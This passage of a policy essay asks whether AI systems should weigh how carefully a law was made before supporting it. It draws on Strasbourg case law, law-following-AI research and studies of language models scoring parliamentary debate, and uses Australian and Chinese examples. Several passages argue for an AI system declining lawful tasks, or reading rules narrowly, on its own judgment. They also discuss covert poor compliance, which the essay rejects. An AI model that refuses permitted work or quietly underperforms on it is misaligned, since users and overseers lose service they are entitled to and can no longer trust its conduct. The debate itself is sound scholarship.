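| Who is heard | The applicant and the government, sometimes with outside organisations | Usually one user or one customer |
| Record | Documents that each side has a reason to produce | What the system has learned, can find or receives from the user |
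| Time | Often years | Often seconds |
| Reasons | A published judgment, with any dissents | At most an explanation to the person who asked |
| Correction | The Grand Chamber can reverse a Chamber | The developer changes the system if it notices the mistake |
| Effect | The state must comply, but national law stays in force until it changes | The system helps or refuses at once |

An AI system's ability to read the documents is the smallest of these problems. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But the seventeen judges in *Animal Defenders* read the same papers and split nine to eight, largely over how much weight to give them, and faster reading would not have settled that disagreement.

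The lack of an opposing party is more serious. Even in *L.B. v Hungary*, where the government took part, the dissenters complained that it had no warning that it would need to defend parliament's work. An AI system that has only a taxpayer's account is in a worse position than the majority was. The committee papers may exist only in Hungarian, or only on paper. If the system finds no record online, it may conclude that nobody weighed the right, although one may exist elsewhere.

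An AI system also works for one of the people involved, whereas a judge has no client. Lawfare reports that some participants at the Cambridge workshop thought law-following AI relies on too simple a picture of one agent and one principal, because real systems have duties to several parties, and those duties can conflict. A system is badly placed to decide whether a rule deserves enforcement if a ministry has bought it to enforce that rule, or if a user has asked it for help getting around the rule.

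Developers could do the grading in advance, publish the results and invite governments to reply. This would deal with the shortage of time and some of the secrecy. It would not give developers any authority over governments, which could ignore the invitation.

Defenders of a process test can answer that nobody needs a treaty to decline to help, and that a printer who turns down a job is not reviewing legislation. This answer is weaker for the few companies whose models are used in most AI products, because their customers have fewer alternatives than a printer's customers do. Kolt expects AI agents in government and the courts to run on a handful of underlying models, so one model's peculiarities would affect many supposedly separate decisions. If those models all refused to help with a law, the effect could be close to suspending it.

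The Court's published reasons are also hard to replace. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, but they warn that current methods often fail to show why a system produced a particular output. Judicial opinions also leave out parts of the reasoning behind them, according to scholarship cited in Lawfare. But the losing side can challenge a court's published reasons in the next case, while a user who gets a one-line refusal from an AI system has very little to challenge.

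### Objections to choosing among laws

Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems which choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and in time erode the rule of law. They acknowledge that similar problems arise when prosecutors decide whom to charge and when judges review legislation. But prosecutors and judges hold public office and other institutions can check them, whereas a developer's policy staff do not have to explain to a parliament why they gave its law a low rating.

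AI systems would apply local rules unequally even if every developer acted in good faith. Engel reports an experiment that gave four leading language models three versions of the trolley problem. When pulling a lever would save five people and kill one, all four models were more willing to act than human participants. When the choice was to push a person off a bridge or sacrifice one patient for five, Claude was very hesitant and the other three models were not. Models that differ this much over a textbook dilemma would probably also differ over whether a parliament had treated a minority fairly. The same statute would then restrict the users of one product more than the users of another.

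Companies also have an interest in how laws are graded. A developer that graded parliaments on how carefully they made laws could easily find fault with those on copyright, data protection or AI, all of which cost it money. Kolt raises this danger for enforcement, since companies could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for business reasons. A developer could remove the most obvious conflict by exempting laws that regulate its own industry from the test, but it would still depend on some governments for contracts and licences. The European Court's judges, who owe their jurisdiction to 46 states, already face complaints that they go easier on trusted countries, and a company with large customers among those countries would face worse complaints.

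An error does more harm when many AI systems act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single American district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent by reinterpreting a statute, and they suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges. A company's internal assessment of a foreign parliament could change agents' behaviour just as widely, with no judge involved.

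Letting an AI system judge how a law was made could also obscure who is responsible. Several workshop participants feared that treating AI agents as having legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users should themselves have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law. That reply works less well for a process test. If a system refuses to apply a statute because it judged the legislative debate inadequate, the company can present its own policy as the system's finding.

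### The cost of obeying everything

These objections are strong reasons not to let AI systems choose freely which laws to follow, but much weaker reasons for them to obey every rule a government issues.

O'Keefe and colleagues support law-following agents partly as a protection against tyranny, because an agent without legal limits might carry out orders that human officials would refuse. This protects people from a government that breaks its own laws, but not from one that can make an order lawful by issuing a decree overnight. Human police officers given such an order might still hesitate, warn somebody or work slowly, while agents built only to be loyal and lawful would carry it out.

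Kolt writes that AI systems that detect and punish every minor offence could end civil disobedience, and could catch people before they could challenge an unjust law in court. He adds that authoritarian governments may use AI agents to suppress dissent. Kolt and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that obey the law selectively, but they also write that systems that never resisted the law would create new problems, perhaps harder ones. They do not say how a developer should reconcile the two concerns.

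Simple obedience to the law also requires choices, which a developer makes for every user. The workshop participants pointed out that somebody has to decide whether a system reads statutes by their wording or their purpose, and how strictly it applies them. Lawfare gives the example of European data protection law, where automatic monitoring could enforce rules that authorities now rarely apply, even if legislators never meant anyone to enforce them so aggressively.

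Grading legislative records may not help people who live under unaccountable governments. A ruler who controls parliament can arrange committees, hearings and a unanimous vote, and the record may look better than that of a democracy where the opposition walked out. Facts about institutions are more useful, such as whether judges ever rule against the government and whether the ruling party can lose an election, which Engel treats as a condition of democratic legitimacy.

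Engel also describes a German constitutional requirement that any interference with freedom or property have an explicit basis in a statute. An AI system could check for a statute far more reliably than it could judge whether a debate was sincere. The check would catch only rules that officials had issued on their own, because a captive parliament can pass statutes too. It would still be useful, because the case for law-following AI relies on the law's legitimacy, and a rule that no legislature has approved lacks even the formal kind.

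An AI system should check how a rule was made only if the rule restricts rights. People who live under an unelected government still need protection from theft and fraud, and they would gain nothing from an AI system that ignored their country's criminal code because unelected officials wrote it.

### What the law compels and what it leaves open

A developer's legal duties do not depend on these grades. If a valid statute requires a company to block material, the company cannot expect a local court to excuse it for disobeying because parliament debated the statute badly. Even if the state loses in Strasbourg, the national law stays in force, as the British ban on prisoners voting did after *Hirst*.

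A company that objects to an order can challenge it in court or stop offering the service in that country. People can see either response and argue about it. If the company secretly instructed its system to comply badly, it would be breaking the law, and showing that the legislature had made the rule carelessly would be no defence.

Somebody also has to work out whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the user and the people affected live. These may all be in different countries. Kolt and colleagues would start from the established legal rules for such conflicts, which generally do not depend on how well each parliament debated its law.

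Most requests to an AI system are not subject to an order of this kind. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal actions. That principle alone does not require an agent to report its users, volunteer for enforcement work or avoid discussing a law's faults. Details vary between countries, but the available choices are usually roughly as follows.

| Situation | What the law settles | What the developer can still decide |
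|---|---|---|
| A statute orders the developer to block certain answers | It must block them or leave the market | Whether to challenge the order, and whether to tell users about it if the law allows |
| A statute forbids users to do something | Users may not do it, and the developer may be liable for helping | How to handle borderline requests, and whether to explain how someone could contest the ban |
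| An official asks for help that he has no power to demand | Nothing, unless the developer has agreed to provide it | Whether to help |
| A law permits something harmful but does not require it | Nobody has to do it | Whether to help |

In some of these cases, how the law was made should make no difference. A woman in France who asks whether she may cover her face in the street needs an accurate answer, whatever anyone thinks of the debate that led to the ban upheld in *S.A.S.* Without that answer, she could face a penalty. Lawfare reminds developers that refusing too much makes a system less useful without making anyone safer, while refusing too little can enable harm to users or others.

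The legislative record is more helpful when a request goes beyond what the legislature decided. No Hungarian statute required anyone to turn the official list of tax debtors into an online map of their homes. Suppose someone asked an AI system to build such a map today, and local law allowed it. The developer could not say that parliament had already weighed the debtors' privacy against the public's interest in the map, because the preparatory papers did not discuss republication. The system can read the record this way without overruling parliament, which never considered the map.

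The same reasoning applies to enforcement. Legislators who accept a minor ban may expect the police to enforce it only occasionally. An AI agent that enforced it against every violation would impose a much heavier restriction than the one they debated. A developer has a good reason to decline that work if the law allows it.

The Danish immigration service has less freedom. Its officials have to apply the expulsion law, and a system they use should not replace parliament's decision with its own opinion of the debate. The developer can decide whether to sell the service a system for this purpose. If it does, the system can still record when each person arrived in Denmark, whether they have children there and what ties they have elsewhere, since a judge will need those facts to decide whether expelling them violates Article 8.

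## Building and testing a conditional rule for an AI system

A developer can let the quality of law-making affect what its system does only where a rule restricts somebody's rights and the law leaves the system a choice. Under conditional deference, the system would then fully support a local rule that meets published conditions and give less support to one that does not. Nobody appears to have built a test for whether a rule meets such conditions. The design below combines existing measures and research with invented, illustrative numbers.

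### Who judges

The model itself could grade a rule during a conversation. It could then take into account what the user wants to do, which matters because the same record can support one application of a rule and not another. But it would often have only the user's account to work from, it might grade the same statute differently the next day, and nobody from the country concerned could respond.

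The developer could instead grade rules in advance. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law, which a system could consult as it works, and a developer could store a grade beside each statute. Every user would then get the same answer, and outsiders could check the grades if the developer published them. But the developer would have a conflict of interest, because some of the laws it graded would cost it money.

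An outside body that published its reasons would be more credible. The closest existing model is the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe advisory body on constitutional law with 61 member states. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) urges states to seek the commission's opinion at the earliest stages of a reform (*Updating the Venice Commission's Rule of Law Checklist*, 2026). A similar body for AI systems would be slow, and most of the world's rules would have no grade for years.

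The best arrangement is probably to split the work. The outside body grades a rule, publishes its reasons and lets the government and the people affected reply. The developer announces whether it accepts the grade. The model then only has to work out whether the user's request falls within the application the body examined. The system follows an ungraded rule unless the rule breaches the floor described below, because the opposite default would penalise countries whose committee papers nobody has translated.

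### What the judge grades

Grading whole countries would be easiest, but a system that deferred only to democracies would not defer to the laws that govern most people, including ordinary criminal codes. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, already rates most countries every year. Democracy Without Borders reports V-Dem's estimate that 74% of the world's population, about six billion people, live in autocracies.

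Country ratings can also change much faster than laws do. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States' score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in a year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. The legislative record of an American statute from the 1990s did not change during that year. Some parts of the rating change too slowly, because V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years.

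Grading institutions is more precise. The judge asks whether an elected legislature voted on the rule, whether the opposition could speak freely, and whether a court could rule against the government. These facts don't show whether a particular restriction is justified, but they help the judge decide how far to trust a record that looks good. A long consultation with no recorded objections means very little where nobody can safely criticise the government.

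Only a grade for the individual rule answers the question the Strasbourg Court asks. This kind of grade also takes the most work, and even a statute may be too broad for a single grade, because one provision may protect privacy while the next restricts speech. A judge should therefore start with the institutions and then grade the provision relevant to the request. A low country score is a reason to examine the provision more closely, but it should not determine the grade.

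### The floor

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, no legislative record can justify torture. An AI system needs a similar minimum standard, but most countries are not parties to the Convention, so the system's developer has to find one elsewhere. The United Nations Convention against Torture is a good starting point, since its parties include countries as different as Australia and China. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency, including freedom from slavery. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so part of the minimum standard would be based on rules that some governments have not accepted.

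The floor should rule out help with only a few things, such as torture and slavery, whatever the local law permits and however carefully a parliament debated it. It should leave the rights to speak, assemble and keep information private to the test, because a floor that included every such right would decide almost every case, and there would be no reason to read a legislative record.

### What the system does when a rule fails

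A rule that fails the test may still be valid law, so the system cannot simply ignore it. The system has three defensible responses and must be open about which one it is using.

The AI system can comply and say so. If local law requires it to withhold information, it tells the user that it is doing so because of a legal restriction and, if the law allows, explains how to challenge the restriction. It should not invent a false answer to hide the omission. Complying in this way is the only lawful response when the law compels the developer and the developer stays in the country.

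Where the rule's text is unclear, the system can read it narrowly, applying it only to the situations that the legislature considered. The reading must be one that a local court could reasonably adopt. Otherwise the system would be disobeying the rule, and the user could be penalized.

The AI system can also decline the task, if the law allows this. It should say that it is declining and why, so that the ministry or company can use another tool or do the work itself. If the system did the job badly on purpose, the customer would not have that choice, and nobody could correct a wrong grade they didn't know about.

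### Three ways to measure deliberation

Political scientists use the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) to score individual speeches. Trained coders record whether the speaker could take part freely, gave reasons, appealed to more than narrow interests, respected other groups and opposing arguments, and looked for a compromise. Experts have applied the index to parliaments for more than twenty years, but coding a single debate can take weeks.

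The DQI measures how well people argue, not whether they weighed a right. In the British debate on prisoner voting, David Davis argued that people who break the law cannot make it. Because this argument has an identifiable premise, it could score two out of three for justification on one recent version of the scale, even though it ignores the prisoner's interest. The index also covers only what people say in the debate, while much of the best evidence about a law may be in studies and consultation papers.

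V-Dem uses experts on each country instead of transcripts. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025) set out the questions in *V-Dem Codebook v15*. For the range of consultation, an expert gives 0 if a leader or a very small group decides alone and 5 if essentially all parts of the political spectrum and all relevant sectors of society take part. Four other questions cover the reasons political leaders give, their appeals to the common good, their respect for counterarguments, and public involvement. QoG's *Deliberative component index*, an entry in the University of Gothenburg's data catalogue, explains that a statistical model combines the five answers into one index.

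The experts have to base their answers on what is "most typical" of a country's politics. The index is therefore helpful background, but it is nearly useless for judging how carefully a single law was made, because a parliament that usually consults widely can still rush one bill through in a week.

The Venice Commission's Rule of Law Checklist, updated in December 2025, is closer to what a grader needs. According to PACE, the new version covers whether the legislature has the main role in making law, whether its delegations of power to the executive are explicit and specific, and whether the procedure includes public debate, rights for the opposition and impact assessments. It also says that AI must not displace democratic deliberation.

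The checklist produces no score. PACE describes it as a holistic guide, not a set of rigid prescriptions, so a developer who turned it into a pass mark would be going against its purpose. The checklist also extends rule-of-law guarantees to private companies whose dominance gives their decisions an effect on citizens comparable to the state's, and it mentions AI providers in this context. Under the checklist, these companies should face independent oversight and judicial supervision. A large developer that used it to grade parliaments would therefore have to meet some of the same standards.

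| | Discourse Quality Index | V-Dem's deliberation indicators | Rule of Law Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Individual speeches | A country's usual practice in a given year | A state's laws and institutions |
| Who applies it | Trained coders, and now language models | Experts on the country | Anyone, including governments and civil society |
| Result | Scores on several dimensions | Scores and a combined index | Answers to questions, with no total |
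| Best use in a conditional rule | Research on how members argue | Background on how much to trust a record | A list of procedural facts to look for |
| Main gap | Studies, consultations and the right itself | The particular law | How much each failing should matter |

Many Strasbourg cases depend on a narrow question, such as whether anyone considered publishing a tax debtor's name without his home address. None of these measures includes such a question, so the grader still has to write one for each rule.

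### How well language models rate parliamentary debate

A language model can read and score a debate at a tiny fraction of the cost of an expert. Researchers have tested the quality of these scores by comparing them with experts' scores or across several models.

In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (working paper 2024, journal article 2025), Bosley tested several models on about 200 speeches from the US Congress that experts had already coded. The most accurate model gave the same score as the experts 68% of the time. Adding worked examples from about 800 other speeches to the instructions reduced errors on most dimensions, but for most models it increased errors in scoring how well speakers justified their demands.

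Bosley concludes that the models perform about as well as human coders or better, but the benchmark is generous. An average error of one point counts as the level of a good human coder, even though one point is the largest possible error on the participation scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The models he tested are also old now.

Liu's bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), compared a group of four models with two trained people on 200 short passages from House of Commons debates about public safety. Liu relied mainly on AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

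| Dimension | Agreement between the two people (AC1) | Agreement between the models and the lead coder (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On these figures, the models look almost interchangeable with a second person. But weighted kappa, a more traditional measure, was only 0.12, 0.25 and 0.05 between the two people on the same three dimensions. Liu explains that kappa can fall sharply when nearly every passage gets the same score. This happened with respect for groups, where about 90% of passages received the middle score. That is a good statistical reason to prefer AC1, but a developer needs a rater that can pick out unusually good and bad debates, and high agreement on ordinary passages is little evidence that it can.

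The disagreement over counterarguments came mostly from the instructions. The lead coder gave the top score to 48% of passages and the other coder to 1%, because they disagreed about whether reframing an objection counts as answering it. The models' scores were closer to the stricter coder's. Liu recommends that people check the models' scores on this dimension until someone rewrites the instructions, and a more capable model would not remove the need for that.

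In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models rate 100 committee meetings on bills in Israel's Knesset. They measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.40 on a version of the standard DQI. It was 0.08 on the level of justification, which is how well speakers supported their demands, so the models' scores there were barely more consistent than chance.

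The researchers then had a model read ten other Knesset transcripts and write new scoring categories. With these, agreement rose to between 0.57 and 0.58. The new categories included how efficiently the chair ran the meeting and procedural decorum, on which agreement reached 0.83 in one version. Part of the improvement may have come from the new categories being easier to score. A scale written from Knesset transcripts may also be unsuitable for comparing the Knesset with another parliament, which a system used in many countries would have to do.

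Agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, so Shizgal and colleagues also compared them with another model's judgments of short exchanges. The rankings were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.66. The other model had matched human judgments on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the researchers had first discarded the exchanges on which their human annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

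Across the studies, models tend to agree on how polite a debate is but disagree on how well it is reasoned. This is a problem for grading a legislative record, where reasoning matters more than politeness. A polite debate can ignore the people it affects, and the grader most needs to know whether members answered the strongest objection.

There is much less evidence on bias. Shizgal and colleagues argue that if models from different companies agree, the scores are less likely to reflect one model's bias. But this check would not detect a bias that all the models share, and the researchers did not examine how bias affected the ratings. Each of the three studies covers a single country's legislature, so none can show whether a model would grade the same debate lower if it were attributed to another country. In tests of chatbot answers in 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that some model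 judges favored longer answers even when the extra length added nothing. If current models do the same with legislative papers, a ministry could improve its grade by writing longer ones.

### How sure the system has to be

Even a perfect grade leaves some doubt about whether the rule is sound, so the developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the chance that the rule is sound, h the harm from following an unsound rule and d the harm from disregarding a sound one. The expected harm is (1 − p) × h from following the rule and p × d from disregarding it. Following the rule has the lower expected harm when p is greater than h/(h + d).

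Suppose that following a bad rule does twice as much harm as disregarding a good one, so that h is 2 and d is 1. The threshold is then 2/3, or about 0.67. In the earlier invented example of process as evidence, a careful process raised the chance that a rule was sound to 0.8, which is above the threshold. Once many legislatures staged their deliberation, the chance given the same record was only 0.63, too low to meet it.

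A legislative record is worth reading only if a good one and a bad one would lead to different decisions. In the example without staging, the chance was 0.8 with a careful process and 0.3 without one, so the record affects the decision when h is between about 0.43d and 4d. With staging, the chances are 0.63 and 0.5, and the record affects the decision only when h is between d and about 1.7d. For a more harmful restriction, the system would not defer, whatever the record contained.

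Grading errors have a similar effect. If the grader misreads one record in five, a passing grade in the example without staging gives a chance of 0.73 instead of 0.8. If it misreads more than about 35% of records, the chance after a passing grade falls below the threshold.

The starting estimate may matter more than any of this. In the example, 60 of every 100 restrictions that come before a court were assumed to be sound. An AI system would also meet many restrictions that nobody has challenged. If 90 of every 100 of those are sound, even one made without a careful process has a 0.72 chance of being sound, and it passes. Nobody knows the real figure, so a developer who picks one is already making much of the decision about when the system should defer.

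With a single threshold, a tiny change in the grade can also turn full support into refusal. Adding a narrow reading as a third response makes the change more gradual. Suppose a narrow reading has a loss of 0.8 if the rule is bad and 0.4 if it is good. With h still at 2 and d at 1, the expected losses are as follows.

| Chance that the rule is sound | Follow fully | Read narrowly | Decline | Cheapest response |
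|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Follow fully |
| 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Read narrowly |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Decline |

With these penalties, the system reads the rule narrowly when the chance is between about 0.57 and 0.75. As a result, a slight grading error usually causes a less serious mistake.

The formula so far uses process only as evidence of whether a rule is sound. It leaves out the argument that an elected parliament has the authority to settle disagreements even when it settles them badly. A developer who accepts that argument can add a penalty, a, for overriding a parliament's decision, whether or not the rule is sound. The threshold then falls to (h − a)/(h + d). With h at 2, d at 1 and a at 0.75, it is about 0.42 instead of 0.67.

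### Australia's minimum age for social media

The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment, received roughly 15,000 submissions, held one short hearing and reported on 26 November. Parliament passed the bill on 29 November, and the age limit took effect on 10 December 2025.

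Judged by its speed alone, the process was poor. Nobody can read 15,000 submissions properly in a few days. Another parliamentary committee had spent months studying social media, but its final report, published days before the bill appeared, did not recommend an age limit of this kind. That inquiry is evidence that Parliament had studied the subject, but much weaker evidence that it had examined this rule. The people the Act keeps off the platforms are also too young to vote.

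The institutions behind the Act are much stronger. An elected parliament voted for it, voters can replace that parliament, and independent courts can hear challenges. The Act also requires an independent review within two years of the age limit taking effect, which could improve the record.

An AI system should explain the Act accurately to a 15-year-old who asks about it, whatever the Act's grade. The grade becomes relevant if a customer wants help going beyond the Act. The age limit applies to accounts, and young people can still view material that platforms show without a login. Suppose a company asks for the account checks that the law requires, and also for a tool that identifies and blocks under-16s reading public pages. The system could build the checks and decline the tool, because Parliament did not decide to restrict public pages and the rushed record is no reason to extend the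 age limit to them.

### China's measures on generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services had a longer consultation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

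The final version added an exemption for research that does not lead to a public service in mainland China, and it softened some duties concerning the accuracy of training data. A grader who checked only the time allowed for comments and whether officials changed the text would therefore rate China's process above Australia's.

That result shows why the grader has to check who benefited from the changes. They mostly helped companies and researchers. The measures kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" and the ban on content that incites subversion of state power, and people who might have objected could not safely campaign against them. No elected legislature voted on the measures, and voters cannot remove the government that issued them. The consultation may be fair evidence that the technical duties are workable, but it is almost no evidence that the limits on political speech are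 justified.

The measures also include provisions against discrimination and for protecting personal information. An AI system has good reason to respect these provisions whoever wrote them, so it would be a mistake to give the whole document a single grade.

| Design | Australia's Act | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the country | Passes, despite the rushed process | Fail, including the provisions that protect people |
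| Grade the institutions | Passes, because an elected parliament voted and courts can review the Act | Fail, because officials answer to no competitive election |
| Grade the single record by time and changes alone | Fails | May pass |
| Grade each provision, after checking the institutions | Weak evidence and strong authority, so follow the Act but do not extend it | Respect the protective provisions, and give the limits on political speech no support beyond what the law compels |

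The choice of judge also matters. An Australian teenager talking to a model would probably give it only the case against the age limit. A developer has a commercial interest in the Chinese measures because they regulate its product. An outside body could take evidence from both governments, but it would struggle to get candid evidence from Chinese users who oppose the speech restrictions.

The threshold can reproduce the last row of the table only if the numbers are chosen to produce that result. In this example, the Australian age limit and the Chinese speech restrictions each have a 0.5 chance of being sound, h is 2 and d is 1. If a is 0.75 for an elected parliament and zero for an unelected regulator, the thresholds are about 0.42 and 0.67, so the Australian rule passes and the Chinese rule fails. The different results come entirely from the value of a. A developer that used such a formula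 would have to publish and defend that value, because otherwise the formula would hide a political judgment.

A company that stays in the Chinese market can have its system openly refuse to discuss forbidden subjects, and can limit the restriction to its service there. If it trains the restriction into a model it sells everywhere, the restriction will also apply to users in countries with no such law.

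### Testing the rule before anyone relies on it

A consistency test gives the system the same record many times while varying the order of the documents, the translation, or the wording of the question. Liu's four models were fairly stable when each was run five times on the same passage, with all five scores matching for 69% of passages on justification and on counterarguments, and for 85% on respect for groups. For a conditional rule, it is more useful to measure how often the system's final response changes, because two scores may differ without affecting the user, while a small change near the threshold can make the system refuse instead of help.

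The test should include some questions whose answers people can check, such as whether anyone discussed home addresses, which committee considered a narrower ban, and on what page the committee explained why it rejected that ban. A grader that can't answer these questions reliably should not score the quality of the debate.

To test for gaming, a team could take a weak record and try to improve its grade without adding any substance. It might insert a long AI-written impact assessment that lists every consideration without investigating any, or add speeches that praise opponents but ignore their arguments. The grade should stay the same. The team could also remove the only document that answers the main objection, which should lower the grade.

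The results can go straight into the threshold. With the earlier figures and h at twice d, a passing record is no longer enough if more than 60% of unsound rules come with one. Testers can measure how easily they produce such records, but not how often governments will try. The tools for producing them are improving. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses an AI-scored version of the DQI to measure the quality of online group discussions and help people deliberate better, but a ministry could use similar feedback to rehearse a debate for a good score.

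A test for national bias gives the system identical records with different country names. Testers could replace Xland and Yland, two invented states with the same ban, with Denmark and Türkiye, or with Australia and China. The grader should assess only the record at this stage, so the name should make no difference. Testers add facts about each country's institutions separately, so that everyone can see how much those facts change the result. They also need original documents in several languages, because a model may recognise a famous debate or read one language better than another.

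A small test can easily miss a difference, so failing to find one would not be enough. Liu's thesis contains a better standard. Before coding began, Liu set 0.10 as the largest acceptable difference in agreement and required the whole range of statistical uncertainty to fall within that limit. A developer could set a similar limit for the gap between countries and publish it before running the test.

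Testers can change the subject of the law in the same way. They could attach one record to a tax on newspapers and then to a tax on AI companies, or to a ban on left-wing protests and then to a ban on right-wing protests. If the grades differ, the law's content or the developer's interests are affecting a grade that should depend only on how the law was made, and the developer should not let the system use the grades to decide whom to help.
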